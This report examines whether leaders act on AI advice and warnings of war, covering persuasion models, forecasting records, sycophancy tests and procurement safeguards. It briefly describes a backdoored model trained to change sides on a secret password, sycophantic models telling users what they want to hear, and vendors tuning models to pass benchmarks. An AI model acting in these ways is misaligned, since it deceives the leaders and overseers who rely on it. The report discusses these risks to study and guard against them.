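*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine how reputation affects the use of AI advice. A decision-maker forms an opinion, hears the AI's recommendation and then makes a final choice. An interpretable AI also shows what evidence it received and which part it treated as important, while an uninterpretable one gives only its recommendation.

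Li and colleagues' main example is medical diagnosis, but their reasoning can be applied to a warning. Suppose there are two clues: field hospitals near the border and a hostile speech. One reveals whether an attack is coming and the other is noise, but nobody knows for certain which is which. An official who disagrees with an AI's warning and expects no attack may have overlooked the field hospitals. Or the official and the AI may have had the same clues but differed on which one matters. Li and colleagues call the first an attention difference and the second a comprehension difference.

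In the model, pointing out an overlooked clue always persuades the official. A different reading of the same clues persuades only an official who has enough doubt about their own judgment. If the AI hides its reasons, the official has to guess why it disagrees. With q as the probability that the official overlooked something, the official's belief becomes:

P(attack) = q × P(attack | overlooked clue) + (1 − q) × P(attack | different reading)

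If q is 60% and the two conditional probabilities are 80% and 40%, the official puts the chance at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%, and acts because that is above the 50% threshold. If the AI had shown that it had only read the same clues differently, the official would have put the chance at 40% and done nothing.

More persuasive advice does not necessarily lead to better decisions. An official who cares only about being right usually decides better when the AI gives its reasons, because they add information. The reasons can help even when the AI and the official agree, since they may include a clue that the official missed and the AI gave little weight.

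This can change when officials care about their careers. Li and colleagues assume that a superior is trying to tell strong officials, who read the clues perfectly, from weak ones, who read them less well than the AI. When an interpretable AI reaches a different conclusion from the same clues, a strong official correctly sticks to their first opinion. A weak official does the same to look strong, and so rejects good advice. When the AI's reasons are hidden, even a strong official follows its advice, in case they overlooked something, so a weak official can follow it too without looking weak. Decisions improve on average if there are enough weak officials.

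The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for warnings to leaders:

| Assumption in the model | Difficulty in practice |
|---|---|
| The official and the AI can miss clues but never see false ones | Enemies plant false clues. The result survives a low rate of them, but reverses if false clues are the only errors |
| The official and the AI make independent errors | Both may rely on the same bad report |
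| The official reasons by Bayes' rule and knows how skilled the AI is | The British officials did not know this and asked for proof |
| The official cares only about reputation | Most leaders also care about the outcome |
| A superior sees the official's evidence, first opinion and final decision | A president has no superior and may never record a first opinion |

If officials expect an attack and the AI predicts none, hiding the AI's reasons can instead narrow the range of officials it persuades. The advantage of hiding reasons may also disappear if auditors later check decisions, because weak officials then find it harder to imitate strong ones.

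Li and colleagues cite two supporting studies from outside government. In one, people followed an AI's advice on transplant drugs more closely when it came without explanations. In the other, staff followed a stock-ordering algorithm they could not interpret more than a similarly accurate one they could. The British officials' demand for reasons seems to contradict this. The difference may be that officials in the model already know how good the AI is, whereas the British officials had no way to judge it.

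Hiding the reasons for a warning would be dangerous because it would also make a mistaken AI more persuasive and prevent the leader from spotting the mistake. A safer way to apply the model would be to have the AI present evidence the official has overlooked before it disputes the official's judgment. Li and colleagues also find that letting people consult an AI privately can improve their decisions, since nobody sees them change their minds. In government, though, private consultation would also remove the record that allows officials to be held accountable for ignoring a warning.

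### How both fears can be right

An analyst with a deadline and no firm opinion may accept an AI's draft without checking it, and a leader with a policy to defend may then reject the finished assessment. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), summarising earlier research, reports that people with stronger opinions are less willing to accept an algorithm's advice. An AI could therefore leave an important report out of a summary without the analyst noticing, and the leader could still dismiss the sound warning that remained.

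Which of the two mistakes is more common also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the cadets treated an AI that was right in 90% of disagreements exactly as they treated the one in the experiment. Over 1,000 disagreements, they would reject correct advice about 750 times and follow wrong advice about 8 times. This is not a forecast, because they would probably learn to trust a better AI, but it shows that ignoring AI can become the more common error as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues, however, cite a review which found that people make more errors from automation bias with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better AI's mistakes would therefore be rarer but harder to catch, and one of them could start a war.

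### Convenient and inconvenient advice

People might also trust AI only when it agrees with them, which an overall measure of trust would miss. *Right, No Matter Why* summarises research that offers some support for this, since people generally favour their own opinion over advice, even good advice. They discount an algorithm's advice less than an individual's, which is mildly encouraging. But receiving advice makes people more confident in their final decision, whether or not they take it. A leader who rejects an AI's warning could therefore end up surer of the original policy.

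People may also choose an AI that gives them the answer they want. In an experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from three AI advisors and later chose among them for new tasks. Their choices shifted towards advisors that had recommended decisions in line with their own values. The second stage also let them decline AI help, which may explain part of the shift, and a decision that fits someone's values is not always convenient. The result is still relevant to governments that use several models. Ellis said the CIA wants multiple suppliers so that no single company can constrain it, but this would also give officials more answers to choose from. A sycophantic model might give them the answer they want without their having to compare models.

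There is very little evidence about how real leaders weigh AI advice when they have a lot to lose. The cadets had no policy to defend, and the British officials faced an invented crisis. The national security professionals gave researchers estimates that did not commit them to any action.

A better experiment would ask serving officials to commit to a policy in front of colleagues during a war game. An AI or a human analyst would then give them an estimate that supported or undermined the policy. Suppose officials accepted 70% of welcome estimates from humans and 30% of unwelcome ones. If the figures for AI were 60% and 40%, officials would be less biased against unwelcome estimates when they came from AI, and if they were 80% and 20%, more biased. Average acceptance would be 50% in every case, so a study that measured only overall trust in AI would find no difference.

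## Whether a proven record would make leaders listen

The British officials had no evidence of how their AI had performed before, and the West Point cadets' advisor was right only about half the time. Leaders might pay more attention to an AI that had been right for years. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI could change society, argued that they would.

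### Shulman's case for AI advisors

Shulman thinks many political questions have better answers than governments usually get, because some people forecast the outcomes more accurately than others. A developer can train an AI to forecast accurately and then test it, for example by giving it information only up to the end of 2021 and comparing its predictions for 2022 with what happened.

A good record would not help much if leaders suspected the AI of working for someone else. Shulman therefore expects them to rely on AIs that their own allies have built or audited. A Republican president who distrusts ChatGPT might accept the same answer from Elon Musk's model, Grok. If engineers from rival parties each trained an AI to predict accurately, and the two AIs gave the same answer, that would be further evidence for it. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing about when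 the dinosaurs lived.

The advice would also serve leaders' own goals by showing them how a decision would affect the next election. If the public could see the advice too, ignoring it would be risky, because voters would know afterwards that the president had rejected the best available estimate. A politician who followed it could cite it to escape some of the blame if things went wrong. Shulman thinks public advice could have an enormous political effect even if only 5% of voters took it seriously.

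His main example is COVID-19:

| Stage | What went wrong, in Shulman's account | What an AI advisor could have done |
|---|---|---|
| First cases in Wuhan | Local officials had career reasons to play the outbreak down | Given them cover for reporting it, and shown national leaders what an epidemic would cost the party |
| Testing in the United States | The Centers for Disease Control botched its own test and blocked others | Shown the president how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election |
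| Buying vaccines | The US government spent too little, and European governments haggled over the price | Shown that each dollar "saved" would cost $10 or $100 |
| Vaccine trials | Regulators caused delays, for instance by going home for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier | Named the causes of delay and proposed deliberately infecting volunteers to get results sooner |
| Vaccination | Many conservatives refused | Told them, through a model they trusted, that refusal was killing conservative voters |

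Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent such a pandemic. Under the cost-loss rule, he is right if the yearly chance of such a pandemic is above 1% and the spending is certain to prevent it. If the spending has a 50% chance of preventing it, the yearly chance must be above 2%.

The vaccine example suits his argument because Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, so what helped him politically also helped the country. A leader's political interests can also conflict with the country's. In the earlier invented example of a failing war with a 30% chance of success, stopping did the leader 9 units of political damage. Failure did 10, so continuing did only 7 on average (10 × 0.7), and an AI that served the leader's interests would recommend it. Making the AI's advice public could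 change the result. If failing after ignoring a trusted AI did 15 units of damage instead of 10, continuing would do 10.5 on average, and stopping would be better for the leader.

But advice about war usually depends on secret information. A leader could keep the AI's assessment classified, or dismiss a public AI's answer because the AI lacked access to that information.

### Objections and replies

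Wiblin objects that people believe all sorts of things against good evidence, and that many would distrust an AI however well it had done. Shulman replies that leaders can act on good advice without convincing everyone else. He adds that science gained influence, despite powerful people who didn't want to hear its results, because its discoveries visibly worked. But that took a long time, and visible success still doesn't persuade everyone, as the refusal of COVID-19 vaccines shows.

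Politicians also compete for power. Wiblin asked whether the Democrats, who were wary of a rapid vaccine while Trump was running for re-election, might have asked their own AIs how to slow it down. Shulman answered that most people would find this appalling. He added that sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong side, and that AI could help voters work out who was responsible. That would work only if enough voters asked an honest AI and believed the answer.

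Shulman himself worries that people will choose AIs that confirm what they already believe. People prefer news that flatters their side, though few would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them. Even the main Soviet propaganda newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth". Someone might ask for an AI that helps protect their faith or values, and get one that reasons normally about whether code will run but differently about politics. Such an AI might, early on, stop the user from thinking about how it works.

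Shulman thinks the danger is greatest in dictatorships. A ruling party could train an AI to make citizens as loyal as possible, use it on its own officials too, and end up with leaders who believe the propaganda. He suggests studying how this happens, so that rulers at least don't delude themselves by accident, and refusing to supply such regimes with powerful models. He still expects AI to improve public understanding on balance, but says things will end up either much better or much worse than today.

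His plan also depends on audits that nobody can yet do reliably. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password and then change sides, and Shulman says it is currently very hard to rule this out. Governments may also start too late. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) warns that if the US government adopts AI slowly now, it may have to rush in a crisis, with less time for testing. Leaders would then start using an AI advisor during the crisis, when they would most need to know its record.

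### The intelligence agencies' forecasting market

American intelligence agencies have already tried offering their analysts forecasts with a measured record. In 2010 the office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, opened a prediction market on a classified network. Participants used points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened. A price of 0.60 for a share that paid one point implied about a 60% chance of the event. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts.

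IARPA also ran a public tournament from 2010 to 2015, in which research teams competed to get the best forecasts out of volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

Samotin and colleagues report that the internal market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, and that the tournament's best methods were more accurate still. But one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market, and nobody the researchers interviewed knew of any attempt to use the tournament's methods in finished reports. The National Intelligence Council managed the market for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, which saw running a permanent service as outside its mission. Funding ended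 in 2020.

### How much better were the forecasts?

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains why the evidence is weaker than it sounds for the common claim that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had secret information. The figure comes from comparing the classified prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts. That method used thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, although several alternatives did almost as well.

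Much of the advantage came from the method of combining the volunteers' forecasts, which weighted people by their past accuracy and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. If many people with different information each say 70%, together they have reason to be more confident than that. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

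It is also uncertain how much more accurate the market was than written analysis. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked five experienced analysts what probabilities the reports implied. On average the market was off by 30 percentage points and the reports by 42. But the analysts had given their own forecasts just before reading each report. As technicalities and colleagues note, analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also seemed to find more accurate forecasts in the reports (the correlation was 0.98), so the exercise may have measured the analysts' skill as much as the reports' accuracy. The market was probably at least a useful second opinion, so neglecting it is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy.

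### Why officials did not use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, all of whom had used the forecasting projects or knew about them, and asked what it would take to make such a programme permanent. They sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
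| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| Its methods were hard to understand | 8% |

The 48% figure supports Shulman, because a record can't persuade people who have never heard of it. One analyst had thought the market was for "people who were bored". But the two more common obstacles would remain even if everyone knew the record. Some officials feared being proved wrong by a system that tracked accuracy. Others disliked a method that gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's.

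One interviewee argued that major decisions rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. But under the cost-loss rule, that difference determines whether to act if acting is worthwhile only when the risk is above, say, 30%. Another interviewee thought that a few stories of correct forecasts that had changed a leader's decision would do more to persuade leaders than any rigorous study of accuracy.

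*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* was written by a former British Treasury adviser who led the team handling the Treasury's economic response to the war in Ukraine and now runs the Swift Centre, which provides forecasting to governments and companies. In the author's experience, forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that officials never asked, while senior officials often don't know which risks to watch and want help with that first.

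Even a relevant forecast may not reach the minister. The author says a minister's private office will probably send back a submission containing a raw percentage as too technical, and recalls ministers who could not read a graph properly. The author thinks numbers are most useful earlier, when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart and have to explain why. Even organisations that champion forecasting often don't use it for their own decisions. The author has a stake in this argument, having struggled to get funding for training officials while forecasting platforms received tens of millions of dollars. But the American interviews point to the same conclusion, that greater accuracy alone would not have solved the problem.

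An AI could remove some of these obstacles, though it can't give officials a reason to want its answers. It can suggest which questions to ask, explain its reasoning in plain words and answer a follow-up within minutes. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

### How good AI forecasters are now

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

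Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the institute compared machines, which keep improving, with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem because professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team against the professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

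| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, so a government would have to choose its AI carefully. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

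Leaders usually need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they attack, impose sanctions or do nothing. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told him that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI predicts that the economy will probably be bad if the opposition wins the next election. This may be because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad, in which case its victory does no harm. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a real war.

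Forecasters also do badly at predicting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

### What no machine can know about a coming war

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI will end strategic surprise. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he argues that an AI often lacks the data it needs because countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, enemies plant false information, and secrecy rules keep agencies' files apart. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States sent no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks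 a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake.

Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. An enemy who sees a country preparing may change its plans. And some events depend on one person's decision, as when a fruit seller's suicide set off the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, use that example and name this as one of the two main obstacles to using AI for warning. The other is that conflicts are rare and records of them are patchy. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote, but better models still have few conflicts to learn from.

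Shulman recognises part of this problem. An AI can practise on the separate lives of millions of people, but there is only one history of the world economy, and learning what happened in 2008 reveals the answers to many related questions. A long record may therefore contain little evidence about the events leaders most fear. For example, an AI that got 950 of 1,000 questions right could have missed all ten that were about surprise attacks.

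These arguments show that an AI will sometimes fail to foresee events, but not that it will fail more often than human analysts, who also lack that data. Brenner goes too far in writing that the future can't be expressed in probabilities, since forecasters' scores show that people and machines can estimate useful probabilities for many political events. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2025), he accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting. Under the cost-loss rule, a leader doesn't need certainty to act. Deception is a more serious limit, because an enemy could learn which signs an AI relies on and fake them. If every agency used the same model, the same deception could mislead all of them.

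Brenner also lists closed minds among the problems AI cannot solve, citing Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Even a perfect forecast would not fix this problem, because it lies with the leader.

### A warning that experts could check

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought their own switch to newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses do not affect those standards.

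Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Both governments had accepted an AI's finding, but it is too early to know how quickly networks will change.

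They didn't have to trust the AI to do so. Experts can check a weakness of this kind by following the mathematics or trying the attack, so the models' past record hardly mattered. No such check exists for a claim about what a foreign leader will do next month.

The warning was also easy to accept for another reason. The switch to new standards was already official policy, so nobody had to abandon a plan or admit a mistake. Comparing it with three earlier cases helps to separate the two explanations:

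| | Experts could check the claim | Nobody could check it in time |
|---|---|---|
| It fitted existing plans | AI finds weaknesses in cryptography, 2026. The US government urges a faster switch. | Netanyahu forecasts that an attack could bring down Iran's government, 2026. Trump attacks. |
| It undermined existing plans | Inspectors show that documents about Iraqi uranium are forgeries, 2003. The CIA agrees, and the invasion goes ahead. | American intelligence doubts that bombing will bring a new government to Iran, 2026. Trump attacks. |

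In all four cases the leaders did what they had already planned or were inclined to do, whether or not anyone could check the claim. The comparison is rough because the forged documents were a small part of the case for war in Iraq. But it suggests that proving a warning true doesn't make a committed leader willing to act on it, as Jervis would expect. A better test would be an AI finding that experts could verify, but that a government could act on only by giving up something it wanted.

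### Why a persuasive advisor is no safer

An AI might also win leaders over by arguing well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A leader with a public policy to defend is probably harder to persuade than a potential donor, but might listen to an AI with these skills when they would ignore a written estimate.

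Persuasive skill can make people accept more false claims as well as more true ones. Suppose an AI gives a leader 100 warnings, of which 60 are right. At first the leader accepts half of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones tend to have weaker evidence. The leader therefore acts on 30 right warnings and 8 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted warnings are right. If a more persuasive AI gets the leader to accept 90% of both kinds, the leader acts on 54 right warnings and 36 wrong ones, and only 60% are right. The AI is as accurate as before, but the leader now rejects only 4 of the 40 wrong warnings instead of 32.

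The extra persuasion might still be worthwhile if missed attacks are much worse than false alarms. In this example, it leads to 24 more justified responses and 28 more needless ones, and a needless response could start a war. Brenner expects a persuasive machine to have a point of view and defend it, and warns that such a machine can itself be surprised.

The useful measure for a government is how much more persuasive an AI is when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers could test this by having the same AI argue for true and false answers to questions experts have already settled, then counting how many officials accept each answer.

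## Safeguards for AI advisors

Some proposed safeguards for AI advisors aim to keep the advice honest, others to make sure disagreement reaches the leader, and others to expose a leader who ignores a warning. Governments have little experience using any of them with AI. A determined leader could get around all of them, though some more easily than others.

### Rules that tell a model to disagree

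AI developers train their models using documents that describe how they want the models to behave. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) drafts a passage for such a document. Under the draft, a model should point out when a decision is unusually important and ask whether the user should make it alone, quickly or with the current information. It should suggest other options if the user sees only two, and disagree openly. It should say when it is raising something the user didn't ask about, so that the user doesn't suspect hidden persuasion. After raising its concerns, it should still help unless doing so would cause harm.

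The draft compares this behaviour with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four invented scenarios. In one, the chief executive of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying behaviour in a new model. The models mostly gave detailed strategic advice and rarely questioned how the chief executive was making the decision. In another, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. A couple of models mentioned only in passing how much good a pandemic preparedness bill could do. These answers suggest that a model can analyse a question well without asking whether it is the right question, but the evidence is weak because one person wrote the scenarios and judged the answers in a couple of days.

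The draft also has a loophole, because it tells the model not to challenge the user's framing if the user would find that frustrating, and leaders who have already committed to a policy are the most likely to be frustrated. Forethought partly makes up for this by telling the model to challenge more as the stakes rise, and to consider whether the user would be grateful in hindsight. For warnings, a stricter rule would be safer, requiring the model to point out in its first answer when the evidence contradicts an assumption the plan depends on, however the user may react. A leader could still switch to another model, or have staff add an instruction to assume the plan will work.

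### Testing for flattery before buying

A government can test a model for sycophancy before buying it by asking the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions. Suppose the model puts the chance of a quick victory at 60% for a user who expects one and 35% for a user who doubts it. The evidence is the same, so the users' opinions account for the 25-point gap. A government could reject any model whose average gap is above, say, 5 points. It would have to measure accuracy too, because a model that answers "50%" to everything has no gap. The government would also need to test the finished system, including any instructions its agencies have added, and repeat the test after each update.

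American federal rules come close to this in one respect. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias tests and for scores on honesty and accuracy. One of its examples is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. But such a test can miss flattery, because a model that tells supporters of both parties what they want to hear might still appear to treat the parties alike.

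Vendors can also run these tests themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged sycophancy in its published summary of Grok 4's risks but gave no meaningful detail about what it was doing to reduce it. An agency would learn more by writing its own questions and keeping them secret until the test was over. Even then, a leader who wanted a flattering advisor could set a lenient pass mark, or pass an honest model and change its instructions later.

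### Holding AI to the standards for human analysts

American intelligence agencies already have rules for honest analysis. After the error over Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, or working method. For example, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. They should not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. The directive also assigns probabilities to some words, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely".

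McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards. Suppose a surveillance team sees a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI that reports only that the suspect "drove evasively" has replaced an observation with a judgment. To comply, it must report what the team saw, label its interpretation as an interpretation, and cite a source for the claim that such driving suggests an attempt to shake off surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, it must revise its conclusion.

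John Borek and Seth Marcotte scored Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the agencies' official rating scale. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best at considering alternatives, explaining why something mattered, and arguing clearly. A clear argument makes weak sourcing harder to notice. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

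The US Air Force is also looking for ways to check models against the directive. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* sets out the research question of how to verify that a model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. A later version, *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, cites a 2025 thesis in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek classified the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a team of human researchers in 60% of cases, and DeepSeek in 53%. These figures don't measure compliance with the directive, and better models have appeared since.

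The July 2026 survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no study in which an AI system fully met the standard for verified intelligence. That standard requires a source for every claim, well-calibrated confidence, open acknowledgement of conflicting sources and a check by a human analyst.

These tests also tend to leave out political independence, which matters most for a leader's advisor. The directive lists it as one of five general standards, separate from the nine on tradecraft. The *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), which rates AI systems from 0 to 3, covers only those nine, and Borek and Marcotte's rating scale was also designed for tradecraft. A model could score well on both and still slant its estimates to suit the user. Asking it the same question for users with opposite opinions would test for this.

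Meeting every standard doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, notes that agencies judge analysis by whether it meets standards, whether it is accurate, and how it affects decisions, and that none of these methods is perfect. Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. Curlee reports that the CIA's director retracted 19 finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, saying, without evidence, that they failed to meet standards of objectivity.

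### The order on "unbiased" AI

The same danger exists in the American government's rules for buying AI. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed in July, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system.

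Much of this would protect accuracy. The first principle resembles Directive 203. The order also gives a real example of the problem, an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing their models' instructions or test results, so they don't all have to build the same kind of model.

But the order also lets a government that wants a particular answer decide whether a model is biased. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has drafted contract terms that would let the government judge models with its own benchmarks. The digital rights group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations object in their comments on the draft that officials have not defined terms such as "objectivity". According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use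 rights requirements* (2026), the first draft also let the government keep its testing methods secret. A developer that could lose a contract over a test it can't see has a reason to guess what the administration wants to hear, which is the same indirect pressure that human analysts face.

The Venezuelan case shows how the order could either protect a model or be used against it. If a model reached the same unwelcome conclusion about Tren de Aragua as the human analysts did, the agency should keep using it under the first principle. But officials could accuse the model of politicizing intelligence, as Tulsi Gabbard's office accused the analysts.

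So far there is more evidence of uneven enforcement than of anyone punishing a model for accuracy. Hickok, whose organisation had complained about Grok, wrote in March 2026 that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok despite examples of the model producing conspiracy theories. In a different dispute, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the Pentagon demanded that a vendor accept "any lawful use" of its AI, and the government labelled the vendor a supply chain risk when it refused. That dispute was about how the government could use the AI, not what the AI concluded, but other developers will have noticed how the government treated a vendor that refused its demands.

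The order may not bind the systems most likely to give warnings of war. OMB exempts national security systems from its guidance, though it encourages compliance. The Pentagon is nevertheless applying the principles to its purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract wording that each part of the department can adapt. The order would be a better safeguard if someone outside the purchasing agency ran the tests and published the questions and results afterwards.

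### When several models share a mistake

A leader who consults only one model may never learn that another disagrees. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) suggests that AI advisors to elected assemblies could debate each other and give dissenting opinions. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of coming attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same attack only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if half of each model's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as the same false report, all three miss the same attack about 10% of the time.

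AI models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. The study used test questions rather than warnings of war, but models advising one government could also share errors because they would be given many of the same secret reports. Three models that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one model alone.

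An agency could make the models' errors less alike by withholding its own current estimate from some of them, or by giving them different sources first. It should also choose the models in advance and show the leader every answer. Otherwise the leader's staff can ask five models and pass on only the answer the leader most wants to hear.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

An AI can also act as a devil's advocate. IARPA, which ran the forecasting tournament, has funded a programme called REASON to build AI that reads analysts' drafts and points out overlooked evidence and weak reasoning.

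Experiments with people suggest that an assigned critic helps less than someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people thought more creatively when faced with a sincere dissenter than with an assigned devil's advocate. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that groups seeking information before a decision tended to prefer information that supported their favoured option, and that sincere disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. An assigned critic can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's advice.

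These experiments used human dissenters, often in small groups of people who had just met. Whether an AI can be sincere is debatable, but a government can tell whether a model reached a different estimate by itself or was told to object. It could record each model's estimate before asking any of them to play devil's advocate. If two of five models predicted an attack at that stage, their estimates would be evidence about the danger, while an argument that an attack is coming, produced on request, would not. Researchers could test whether leaders take independent estimates more seriously than assigned objections.

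Directive 203 already requires agencies to tell their readers about significant differences in judgment. But a leader can read a dissent and do nothing, as happened in Israel, where nobody had to respond to the devil's advocate unit.

### Records and written reasons

A record makes it harder for a leader to deny having received a warning. For an AI, the record would include each question and answer, the time, the version of the model and the instructions it was given. To make tampering detectable, a computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and include it in the next one. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the following entry. An outside body keeps the latest hash, so that nobody can hide a change by recalculating all the later hashes. Investigators would then have the prompts and answers that they lack for the war with Iran. But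 the record would not include questions someone asked on a private phone.

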